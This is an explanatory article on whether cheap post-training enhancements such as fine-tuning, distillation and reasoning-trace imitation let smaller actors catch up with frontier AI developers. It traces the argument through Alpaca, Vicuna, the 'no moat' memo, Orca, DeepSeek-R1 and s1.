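# Cheap capability enhancements and their spread to less-resourced actors

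## The argument that cheap improvements let small actors catch up

A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves an artificial intelligence (AI) model after the first and usually most expensive stage of its training. Developers may train the model further on a small dataset, connect it to a web browser, or let it compute for longer before it answers. Most such techniques cost far less than building a new model from scratch. Since 2023, some researchers have warned that people with little money or hardware could therefore come close to what the richest laboratories can do, and that laws selecting models by the computing power used to train them would miss this.

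Enhancements clearly do work, and many of them are cheap. It is much less clear that they let small actors catch up, since leading actors can use them too.

### How developers build a model and improve it

Most of the models at issue are language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. Their abilities depend on their weights, billions of numbers that start out random. In pretraining, developers run a huge amount of text through the model, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions of what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers measure the amount of computing,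 or compute, in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Common estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, are about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use because it continues text and may respond to a question with another question. Fine-tuning fixes this by training the model further on a comparatively small dataset. The dataset may contain answers that people wrote or answers that a stronger model produced. Training on a stronger model's answers is called distillation, with the stronger model as teacher and the weaker one as student. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, its attempts are scored, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. In mathematics and programming, an ordinary computer program can often do the scoring.

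Other enhancements don't change the model's weights. Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, for instance to write out a long chain of reasoning or to make a hundred attempts and keep one. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all users, but test-time compute costs money for every question. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, examines this recurring cost in *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, but notes that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast.

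What an outsider can do with a model depends on how they access it. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, fine-tune it however they like and train away its safeguards. The developer cannot take the weights back. A closed model stays on its developer's computers. Customers send it text and receive text, and the developer can monitor their requests, charge for them, refuse them or close the account. Some developers also sell fine-tuning under the same controls. Scaffolding and repeated attempts work with either kind of access.

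### The 2023 paper behind the argument

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) gathered published results on enhancements and tried to put them all on one scale. Their unit, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the enhancement's improvement. For example, the gain is 5 if giving a model a calculator raises its score as much as training it with five times the compute would.

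The gain was above 5 for most of the surveyed techniques and above 20 for many. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Running the improved model often took no extra compute, but in some cases it took a hundred times more.

One of their estimates shows how the percentages get so small. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI wanted their GPT-3 models to do better at mathematical word problems. They had a model write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, and then fine-tuned that same model to predict which solutions were correct. The result was a verifier, a model that judges candidate answers. Solutions averaged about 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the verifier's training data came to

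7,500 × 100 × 200 = 150 million tokens.

Training the verifier used 150 million tokens, compared with 300 billion for pretraining. The verifier is the same size as the model it came from, so each token takes about the same compute in both stages, and training the verifier took about 0.05% of the compute used for pretraining. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites $4.6 million of cloud computing as the minimum cost of training GPT-3, and 0.05% of that would be around $2,300.

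A model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 candidate solutions to each new problem, and the verifier picked one. Together they outscored a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to pretrain.

The 0.05% figure, though, excludes writing the problems and generating the 750,000 model solutions needed for training. Davidson and colleagues did not estimate labour costs for any technique. After training, each answer took about 200 times the compute of an ordinary one. The researchers also worked at OpenAI, which had GPT-3's weights and did not publish them. An outsider with $2,300 would have needed OpenAI's cooperation or a weaker model.

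Davidson and colleagues wanted governance to cover enhancements and deployment as well as training, with a "safety buffer" for techniques nobody had invented yet. Few organisations can afford the chips to pretrain one of the most capable models, so a government that monitors large collections of chips could find those pretraining runs, but it would not find somebody fine-tuning with a two-thousandth of the compute. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) looked at falling costs more broadly in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argued that governments trying to control a fixed level of capability would have to oversee ever smaller actors, someday perhaps individual citizens. They considered this impractical and undesirable, and urged societies to put more effort into withstanding harmful uses.

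The 2023 numbers need careful interpretation, and Davidson and colleagues were more careful with them than some later readers. They ran no experiments of their own, and inventors of a technique tend to report the benchmarks, or standard tests, on which it does well. A huge gain can also mean that extra training does little for a particular test. The fine-tuning that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, had an estimated gain above 3,900 at following instructions and no gain on many other language tests. So a gain of 5 on one test does not make a model as good overall as one with five times the training compute. The first edition of the experts' report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described the finding to governments as an improvement in systems' capabilities about equal to five times more resources, in a sentence that did not limit the improvement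 to particular tests.

The cost figure is also out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, which covers everything after it. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason at length, and extra post-training compute became at least as useful, proportionally, as extra pretraining. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could reach the same performance with $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Enhancements therefore look more powerful than they did in 2023, and the leading companies responded by putting much more compute into them.

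A company that starts from somebody else's weights can also end up spending heavily. Cursor, a San Francisco firm that sells a programming assistant, built its model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI had published. The newsletter handyai (2026) reports in *Model Drop* that 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute went to Cursor's own further training. If that is right, the enhancement took more than five times the compute of the base model. Cursor is training its next, much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. Post-training enhancements therefore include projects like Composer 2.5 that are beyond a hobbyist's reach, as well as ones a hobbyist could afford, such as the $2,300 verifier.

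### The five premises

Getting from "enhancements are cheap" to "small actors can catch up" takes several steps, and each of them can fail separately.

1. Enhancements are cheap, even after adding labour, data, failed attempts and running costs to the price of the fine-tuning.
2. They spread from their inventors to other people.
3. They work on models that small actors can obtain.
4. They help followers more than leaders.
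5. The gains are real outside benchmarks.

The second premise is perhaps the easiest to believe. AutoGPT, a free scaffold that prompts GPT-4 to break a goal into sub-tasks and work through them, was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2023. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists other routes: publications, rumours, training on a leading model's outputs, working backwards from its behaviour, or learning that something is possible. But leading developers publish less than they used to. OpenAI gave details of GPT-2's architecture and data in 2019 but, as Pilz and colleagues note, almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. A method that stays secret spreads only when employees change jobs or someone else rediscovers it.

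The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a general reason to doubt the fifth. It describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release often overstate how useful a system is in practice. That applies to every model, but a team with little money is more tempted to tune for the test, because a good score is the cheapest way to get noticed.

Part of the argument can be right even if the rest is wrong. If enhancements help leaders as much as followers, small actors do not catch up, but they still end up with better models than before.

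### Why the leaders may stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues wrote about the falling cost of training in general, but their reasoning applies fairly well to enhancements. They treat a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* that a developer spends on training compute, so that *p = f(i)*. Better chips and algorithms raise the whole curve *f* over time. More actors can then afford any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Any given budget also buys more performance than before, which they call the performance effect. Because this is true of the largest budgets too, the biggest investors keep reaching new capabilities first, even as existing ones spread.

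This result rests on simplifying assumptions, which Pilz and colleagues then relax one at a time. The gap widens if leaders raise their spending faster than others or keep their discoveries to themselves. It closes on tasks with a performance ceiling, because leaders who reach the ceiling can't improve further. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better one. The most important assumption here is that actors can use only models they trained themselves, which doesn't hold when developers publish their weights. A team that downloads a model doesn't have to pay for pretraining, and its starting point depends on what a richer actor chose to release.

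The access effect may also be weaker for small budgets than the averages suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that pretraining had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scales they could account for less than a hundredfold improvement. They attribute most of the rest to changes that help more as compute grows. Switching from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8 at one level of performance and 29 at a more demanding one. They infer that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more compute. Their own models were tiny, with under 30 million weights, so the large-scale figures are extrapolations, and the work covers only pretraining.

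Heim and Koessler (2024) accept in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the gains from enhancements can be equivalent to using 5 to 20 times the training compute. They expect these gains to raise models' absolute capabilities but to have much less effect on how models rank against others with orders of magnitude more pretraining. They think it unlikely that enhancements will let a model "leapfrog" generations. Some techniques also work better on larger models, which would favour whoever has the largest.

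Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a gain of 5 equals about 14 months of growth, and a gain of 20 equals about 26 months. OpenAI historically used around 100 times more compute for each numbered generation of GPT. So a follower that alone had a typical enhancement would advance by less than one generation, on the tests where the enhancement works. Combining several enhancements might take it further, though Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns and lacked the data to check.

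Later evidence mostly supports Heim and Koessler. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the near-best performance that models reach after post-training for each amount of pretraining compute. This upper limit rises with compute more consistently than the scores of base models without post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a controlled experiment on models trained on records of human games and then given puzzles. For a given model size, the version with stronger pretraining stayed ahead after fine-tuning. The experiment's largest pretraining compute budget was about 300,000 times smaller than GPT-4's, so the result is suggestive at best. Even if the upper limit rises with compute, a small model with excellent post-training can still beat a larger one with poor post-training.

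Distillation does not fit this view well, because it needs a teacher that is better than the student. The owner of the best model therefore cannot use distillation to advance the frontier, but everyone behind can use it to improve their own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation can speed the spread of advanced capabilities even from closed models, and that some researchers have distilled models with as few as 1,000 examples.

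Followers can also save on exploration. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A competitor who learns which ideas worked can skip much of that. If this happens on a large scale, followers should spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did. The share was 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax, but 12.3% at Z.ai, also Chinese, which is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu rightly decline to conclude much from three companies.

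So the fourth premise looks false for techniques that anyone can apply to their own best model, but true for copying. Copying is limited, however, because a student model that depends on a teacher's answers gets its advantage from work the teacher's developer has already done, and it needs a new teacher whenever the frontier advances.

### Four kinds of less-resourced actor

"Small actor" covers very different people and organizations. Pilz and colleagues divide everyone behind the large investors into "secondary actors", mostly companies with modest budgets, and "compute-limited actors", who range from academics to individuals. A finer division is more useful when discussing enhancements.

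Large companies with perhaps a tenth of frontier compute can pretrain their own models, and some do so with less. Over the year that Denain and Wu examined, MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute and Z.ai spent $216 million, roughly 3% and 4% of OpenAI's figure for 2024. These companies do not need others to publish weights, but they stand to gain from the leaders' knowledge of what works. They are the only group here with a realistic chance of staying close to the frontier in all areas.

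Start-ups and academic teams usually build on someone else's base model. Whether fine-tuning takes 0.05% or 10% of the resources used for pretraining decides whether their project happens. They can do very well on a narrow task, but they depend on other companies continuing to release good weights. Cursor was one of the richer companies in this group until it began training from scratch.

Hobbyist communities have little hardware but a lot of unpaid time, so the cost they can most easily cover is labour, which Davidson and colleagues left out. Members share what they make, so an improvement that one of them finds is soon available to anyone looking for it. But they are less likely to do the slow, careful testing that would show whether an improvement is real.

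For criminals and lone attackers, the absolute capability of the models within reach matters, not the leaders' advantage. Heim and Koessler agree that enhancements can raise that capability. A person who wants a convincing phishing email or a working piece of malicious code needs a model that is good enough for the job and, preferably, unmonitored. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first with the large investors and then to spread. They want governments and developers to use the time in between to prepare, possibly by using the leaders' better models for defence. That might succeed in computer security, since a stronger model could find a weakness before a weaker one exploits it. They are less hopeful about biology,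 where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a worse one.

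## Alpaca, Vicuna and the imitation models of 2023

The first large test of the argument came in the spring of 2023, after Meta lost control of the weights of its LLaMA models. Meta had announced LLaMA on 24 February as a family of base models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (hence names like LLaMA-13B). *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) explains that researchers could apply for the weights under a noncommercial licence and that Meta would decide case by case. On 3 March, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes a Meta spokesperson who conceded that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy.

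In June, three months after LLaMA's weights began circulating, two US senators asked Meta whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's servers instead of giving them the weights. In their letter, they called Meta's protections "seemingly minimal" (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023).

### Two chatbots for a few hundred dollars

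Like other base models, LLaMA was bad at following instructions. On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford showed in *Alpaca* that this could be fixed cheaply. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and used samples of these to prompt text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's closed models, to generate 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500 in fees. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on this data for three hours on eight A100 chips, which would cost under $100 to rent from most cloud companies. Five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had produced which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

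Vicuna followed on 30 March, from students and professors at five universities working together as LMSYS. They paid OpenAI nothing for data, instead collecting about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the cost of fine-tuning LLaMA-13B at around $300. It would have been about $1,000 without spot instances, which are spare cloud machines discounted because the provider can take them back at any moment.

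Neither price includes labor or the cost of pretraining LLaMA. According to Meta's paper, *LLaMA* (2023), pretraining took 82,432 chip-hours for the 7B model and 135,168 for the 13B model. Alpaca's fine-tuning took 24 chip-hours, or 0.03% of the 7B figure, and Vicuna's took about 192, or 0.14% of the 13B figure. At $4 per chip-hour, roughly what the Stanford group paid, pretraining LLaMA-7B alone would have cost about $330,000. Meta used 2,048 chips for about five months to develop the whole LLaMA family.

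Taori and colleagues soon closed their public demo of Alpaca, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. The training recipe and data stayed online, so anyone with the LLaMA weights could reproduce the model.

### Where the figure of 90% came from

LMSYS announced that Vicuna had reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. To get this number, the team had GPT-4 write 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories that ranged from role-play to programming. For each question they put Vicuna's answer and a rival's answer into one prompt, and asked GPT-4 to mark both out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Vicuna's marks added up to 638 and ChatGPT's to 693:

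638 / 693 = 0.92.

The team put an asterisk beside the figure and described the test in a footnote as "fun and non-scientific", but most people who repeated the number left out the asterisk.

A ratio of scores like this is hard to interpret. Vicuna's total rose to 694 when its answers were compared with those of plain LLaMA-13B, and to 704 when they were compared with those of an Alpaca of the same size, so a weaker opponent raised its score by up to 10%. Plain LLaMA often failed to follow instructions but still scored 513, which by the same arithmetic would give it about 74% of ChatGPT's quality without any fine-tuning.

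Members of the team then examined the judge more carefully in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). They found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of cases where both named a winner, while the experts agreed with each other in 81%. So GPT-4 predicts fairly well which answer people will like. It was much worse at detecting errors. When they showed it answers to ten mathematics problems, in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 gradings, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked directly. Giving it a reference answer cut the failures to three.

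Their results varied widely by subject, which the original single percentage did not show. In a contest among six models, Vicuna-13B won 47.5% of its comparisons on the humanities, not far behind the 53.8% for GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model line that ChatGPT launched with. In mathematics, Vicuna won 18.0% and GPT-3.5 won 63.8%. The original rating was reasonable evidence that Vicuna gave pleasant answers to everyday requests, but very weak evidence about anything a reader would have to check.

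### The "no moat" memo

In early April a document titled "We Have No Moat" circulated inside Google. Its author, whom Fortune (2023) names as the senior engineer Luke Sernau, thought that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over people improving LLaMA at home. Someone shared it on a public Discord server, and on 4 May the newsletter SemiAnalysis published it as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), with a note that its editors disagreed. The document became the popular statement of the catch-up argument.

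Sernau emphasized low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which makes fine-tuning even cheaper. A model stores its weights in large tables. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves these numbers unchanged and learns a correction, made by multiplying two thin tables, for example one of 4,096 × 8 and one of 8 × 4,096. Together these hold only 65,536 numbers. Sernau estimated that such a correction cost about $100 for the most popular sizes of model, and noted that people could share corrections without sharing Meta's weights.

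He also believed that the corrections would accumulate. One person could add better dialogue, another could add reasoning or tool use on top, and together these improvements would soon outweigh the model's small size. A company that trained a giant model from scratch would have to throw such improvements away each time. He wrote that the best small models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT".

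Sernau was right about cost and speed. Within weeks of LLaMA's leak, people were running it on a MacBook and fine-tuning it on single consumer graphics cards. The evidence for his claim about quality was weaker, and he called Vicuna's evaluation method "suspect". He gave more credit to Koala, a chatbot from the University of California, Berkeley, because real people had compared it with ChatGPT and more than half the time either preferred Koala or had no preference.

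### What Koala's developers found when they looked again

All seven of Koala's developers and one other researcher wrote the best-known criticism of imitation models, which came out later that May. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) examined what a student model learns from ChatGPT's answers. The team gathered about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. They trained LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and the much weaker GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on portions of this material that ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

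About 70 crowd workers then compared the student models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The ratings cost about $5,000, more than eight times the price of making Alpaca. Gudibande and colleagues write that they were surprised by how good the models looked.

But more imitation data left scores about flat, or lowered them, on three tests with known right answers: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs; and Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia. Moving to a larger base model steadily raised scores on all three. It also raised the human ratings, which had stopped improving early on as the team added data.

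The scores on Natural Questions also show that imitation can work well when it has a narrow target. For this part the team had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of the test:

| Model and training data | Score on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, no fine-tuning | 20 |
| LLaMA-13B, broad ChatGPT conversations | 15 |
| LLaMA-13B, 6,000 questions like those in the test | 27 |
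| ChatGPT | 31 |

Training on the broad conversations made the model worse at recalling facts, while training on the small targeted set closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT. Imitation can therefore help a lot when someone needs a model for a single task. But Sernau's idea that improvements simply accumulate looks doubtful if training for conversation makes the model less accurate elsewhere.

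The raters were responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the imitation model trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model compared two reinforcement learning algorithms using the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge were unlikely to notice.

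A student model can easily copy ChatGPT's style because nearly every answer is fluent, orderly and confident, whereas a particular fact may appear in one conversation or in none. LLaMA-13B was pretrained on a trillion tokens, 6,700 times as many as the largest imitation set contained. Gudibande and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to bring out information it already contains. They warn that training a student to repeat facts it has no other basis for may teach it to guess.

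They acknowledge several limits to their experiments. They tried only supervised fine-tuning on data that was easy to collect and used a base model's size as a proxy for its quality. Some of the test questions may also have been in ChatGPT's training data.

### Better data, and the reply from Orca

Other groups soon found that imitation could raise test scores after all. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, fine-tuned LLaMA models on twelve datasets. Training the 13B model on ShareGPT conversations raised its score on grade-school mathematics from 14.5 to 27.0 and its MMLU score from 42.3 to 49.3. Zheng and colleagues raised LLaMA-7B's MMLU score from 35.2 to 47.1 by training it on their full set of conversations, but only to 37.3 with 3,000 conversations. GPT-4 rated the chat answers of the two fine-tuned versions about the same, so its ratings reflected almost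 none of the improvement in knowledge.

It isn't clear why Gudibande and colleagues found no improvement where others found gains. The data and training settings differed, and nobody in this exchange ran the comparison that would settle it. But a higher score after imitation doesn't necessarily mean that the student copied knowledge from its teacher. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the 13B model with the best MMLU score (50.6) was fine-tuned on Flan V2, a collection of older academic datasets with human-written instructions. Meta's LLaMA paper had reported a similar gain from brief fine-tuning on instructions. GPT-4 chose the Flan model's terse answers over those of text-davinci-003 3.2% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the ShareGPT model. Across the 13B models, the rate at which GPT-4 chose a model's answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in an answer.

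The two groups agreed about base models. Fine-tuned on the same data, Meta's later LLaMA-2-7B averaged 45.7 across the tests and the original LLaMA-13B averaged 45.2, so better pretraining helped about as much as doubling the model's size. Fine-tuning also helped the strongest base model least. It raised LLaMA-65B's MMLU score by half a point but lowered its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, by 3.7 points. The fine-tuned 65B model averaged 56.7, compared with 72.3 for ChatGPT and 86.9 for GPT-4.

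The most direct reply came from Microsoft in June 2023. Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues suspected that the problem was the training data, since a finished answer shows little of how to reach it. They instructed ChatGPT and GPT-4 to think step by step and justify their answers, and collected about five million such explanations from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on these explanations to produce Orca. They tested it on BIG-Bench Hard, where the questions have right answers and a confident tone does not raise the score. Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna-13B and about level with ChatGPT.

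Orca showed that a student model can copy some ability as well as style, and that the phrase "false promise" was too sweeping. Much of the criticism still held. Gudibande and colleagues had said that broad imitation would take far more data, of higher quality, and Orca's developers used over a hundred times as many examples as Alpaca's. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's detailed explanations takes about 2.5% of the compute used for pretraining and gives a compute-equivalent gain of around 10. For LLaMA-13B that would be about 3,400 chip-hours, about eighteen times what Vicuna took, plus the cost of the explanations. This is still cheap for a company or a well-funded university group. Orca also remained well behind GPT-4, the stronger of its two teachers, and like Alpaca and Vicuna, it started from weights that Meta had paid to train.

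From early 2025, imitators could also train on reasoning traces, the long working that newer models write out before they answer. Small models trained this way began to pick up much more of the mathematical and programming ability of the models they imitated.

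## DeepSeek-R1 and the low-cost copies of reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. It did not publish how it had trained o1 to work through problems at length before answering. Eight months later, anyone could download a model that roughly matched o1 in mathematics, read an outline of how it was trained, and train other models on more than a million examples of its reasoning. By then, small research groups had also made weaker reasoning models, in one case with 26 minutes of fine-tuning.

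### How the method spread

OpenAI described its approach to o1 as large-scale reinforcement learning but shared no details, according to *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on one of the cheapest copies. Still, competitors could see from o1 that the idea worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others realise they can do it too and put effort into it. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had its own version within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, the gap between the two laboratories was probably longer than that, because OpenAI must have finished o1 some time before announcing it.

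| Date | Release | What others could use |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Evidence that the idea worked, and a hint about reinforcement learning |
| November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, from Alibaba's Qwen team | Weights, but no method |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Weights and a detailed paper |
| Early January 2025 | Sky-T1, from the NovaSky group | Weights, and 17,000 training examples made with QwQ |
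| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Weights, and a paper on how DeepSeek trained it |
| Within weeks of R1 | s1, from Stanford and other institutions | Weights, code, and 1,000 examples made with a Google model |
| Seven days after s1 | s1.1 | The same 1,000 questions with R1's reasoning |
| By May 2025 | Seven public datasets of R1's reasoning | Up to 1.4 million examples each |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, took about four months to follow o1 with R1. It had thousands of chips and its own base model, and its researchers had already published the reinforcement learning algorithm they used for R1. The university groups had far less hardware but were faster, partly because they could start from published weights and the written reasoning of an existing model, and partly because they attempted less.

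According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek did not release its training data or the settings for several training stages, so outsiders had to work these out for themselves. But they could ask R1 as many questions as they could pay for and save its answers. Two projects that did this trained 32-billion-parameter models that scored 72.7% and 73.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), compared with 72.6% for DeepSeek's own model of that size. The AIME is a contest for strong American school students, with 30 problems a year. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it.

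People also carry methods between companies when they change jobs, which is harder to trace. Epoch AI mentions researchers who moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, but cites no example of anyone taking o1's method to a competitor.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes two models trained from this base. The first, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Each round of training had four steps:

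1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
2. A program checked the final answers. It compared mathematical answers with the known result and ran computer code against test cases. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, with a further reward for laying out the working and the answer in the required format.
3. The algorithm compared each answer with the other 15 answers to the same question. It subtracted the group's average reward and divided by the group's standard deviation.
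4. It then adjusted the weights so that answers with above-average rewards became more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far the model could move at once.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, then ignoring the format reward, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.7, and each wrong one gets −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. Training therefore needs questions the model can solve some of the time, which is one reason a strong base model helps.

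The algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older alternative trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict rewards. GRPO saves the compute needed to train that second model by using the group's average reward instead.

R1-Zero went through 10,400 rounds of training and generated about 5.3 million answers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. The word "wait", which the model uses to interrupt itself and reconsider, was rare early in training but became common after about round 8,000.

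R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, which people and DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten from R1-Zero's correct solutions. It then applied reinforcement learning, with an added reward for staying in one language. Next, it used the resulting model to generate many solutions, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned the base model again on about 600,000 of these plus 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other ordinary tasks. Finally, it applied more reinforcement learning, partly to make the model helpful and harmless.

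The AIME scores after these four stages were 59.0%, 74.0%, 78.1% and 79.8%. The final model was barely better at this exam than R1-Zero, which was trained without the rewritten examples. The extra stages mostly made the model more pleasant to use. R1 scored 87.6 on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model picks the tested model's answers as better, compared with 24.7 for R1-Zero.

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 scored 79.2%. On the 2025 exam, which took place after R1's training, R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%, so memorised problems cannot explain most of R1's ability. The gap was larger outside mathematics and competitive programming. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, R1 scored 30.1 and o1 scored 47.0.

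### Smaller models trained on R1's working

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 fine-tuning examples to train six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. It trained them only by fine-tuning on finished solutions, without reinforcement learning. The table compares the four Qwen models with R1 and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not write out long reasoning. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions.

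| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o | not published | 9.3% | 49.9% |

The smallest model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME but 16 points lower on the science questions, so anyone who saw only the AIME result would badly overestimate it. Performance also depended heavily on the choice of base model, as well as its size. The distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters got 70.0% on the AIME, about the same as the Qwen model with 14 billion.

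The models distilled from R1 did much better in mathematics than the imitation models of 2023, probably because a reasoning trace shows each step toward an answer, and because DeepSeek could discard the traces that ended in a wrong answer.

DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning, without a teacher model. After more than 10,000 rounds, Qwen scored 47.0% on the AIME, 25.6 points less than the same base model fine-tuned on R1's solutions. Early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful gain on the AIME. If a strong reasoning model is available, a small actor with a fixed budget would do better to copy it than to repeat the process that created it.

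### s1 and the word "Wait"

Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest way to produce a good reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics but also science olympiads, law school admission tests and crosswords. They had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking generate reasoning and an answer for each question, then discarded nearly all of the material.

The team removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, leaving 51,581 questions. It then dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496, and had Anthropic's Claude sort these by subject. The final set had 1,000 questions across 50 subjects. The team took 384 of them straight from sources it trusted. It chose the rest by repeatedly picking a subject at random and then a question within it, favouring questions with long reasoning traces. Gemini had answered only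 53.6% of the 1,000 correctly, but the team kept the wrong answers because it wanted the student model to learn how to reason through a problem.

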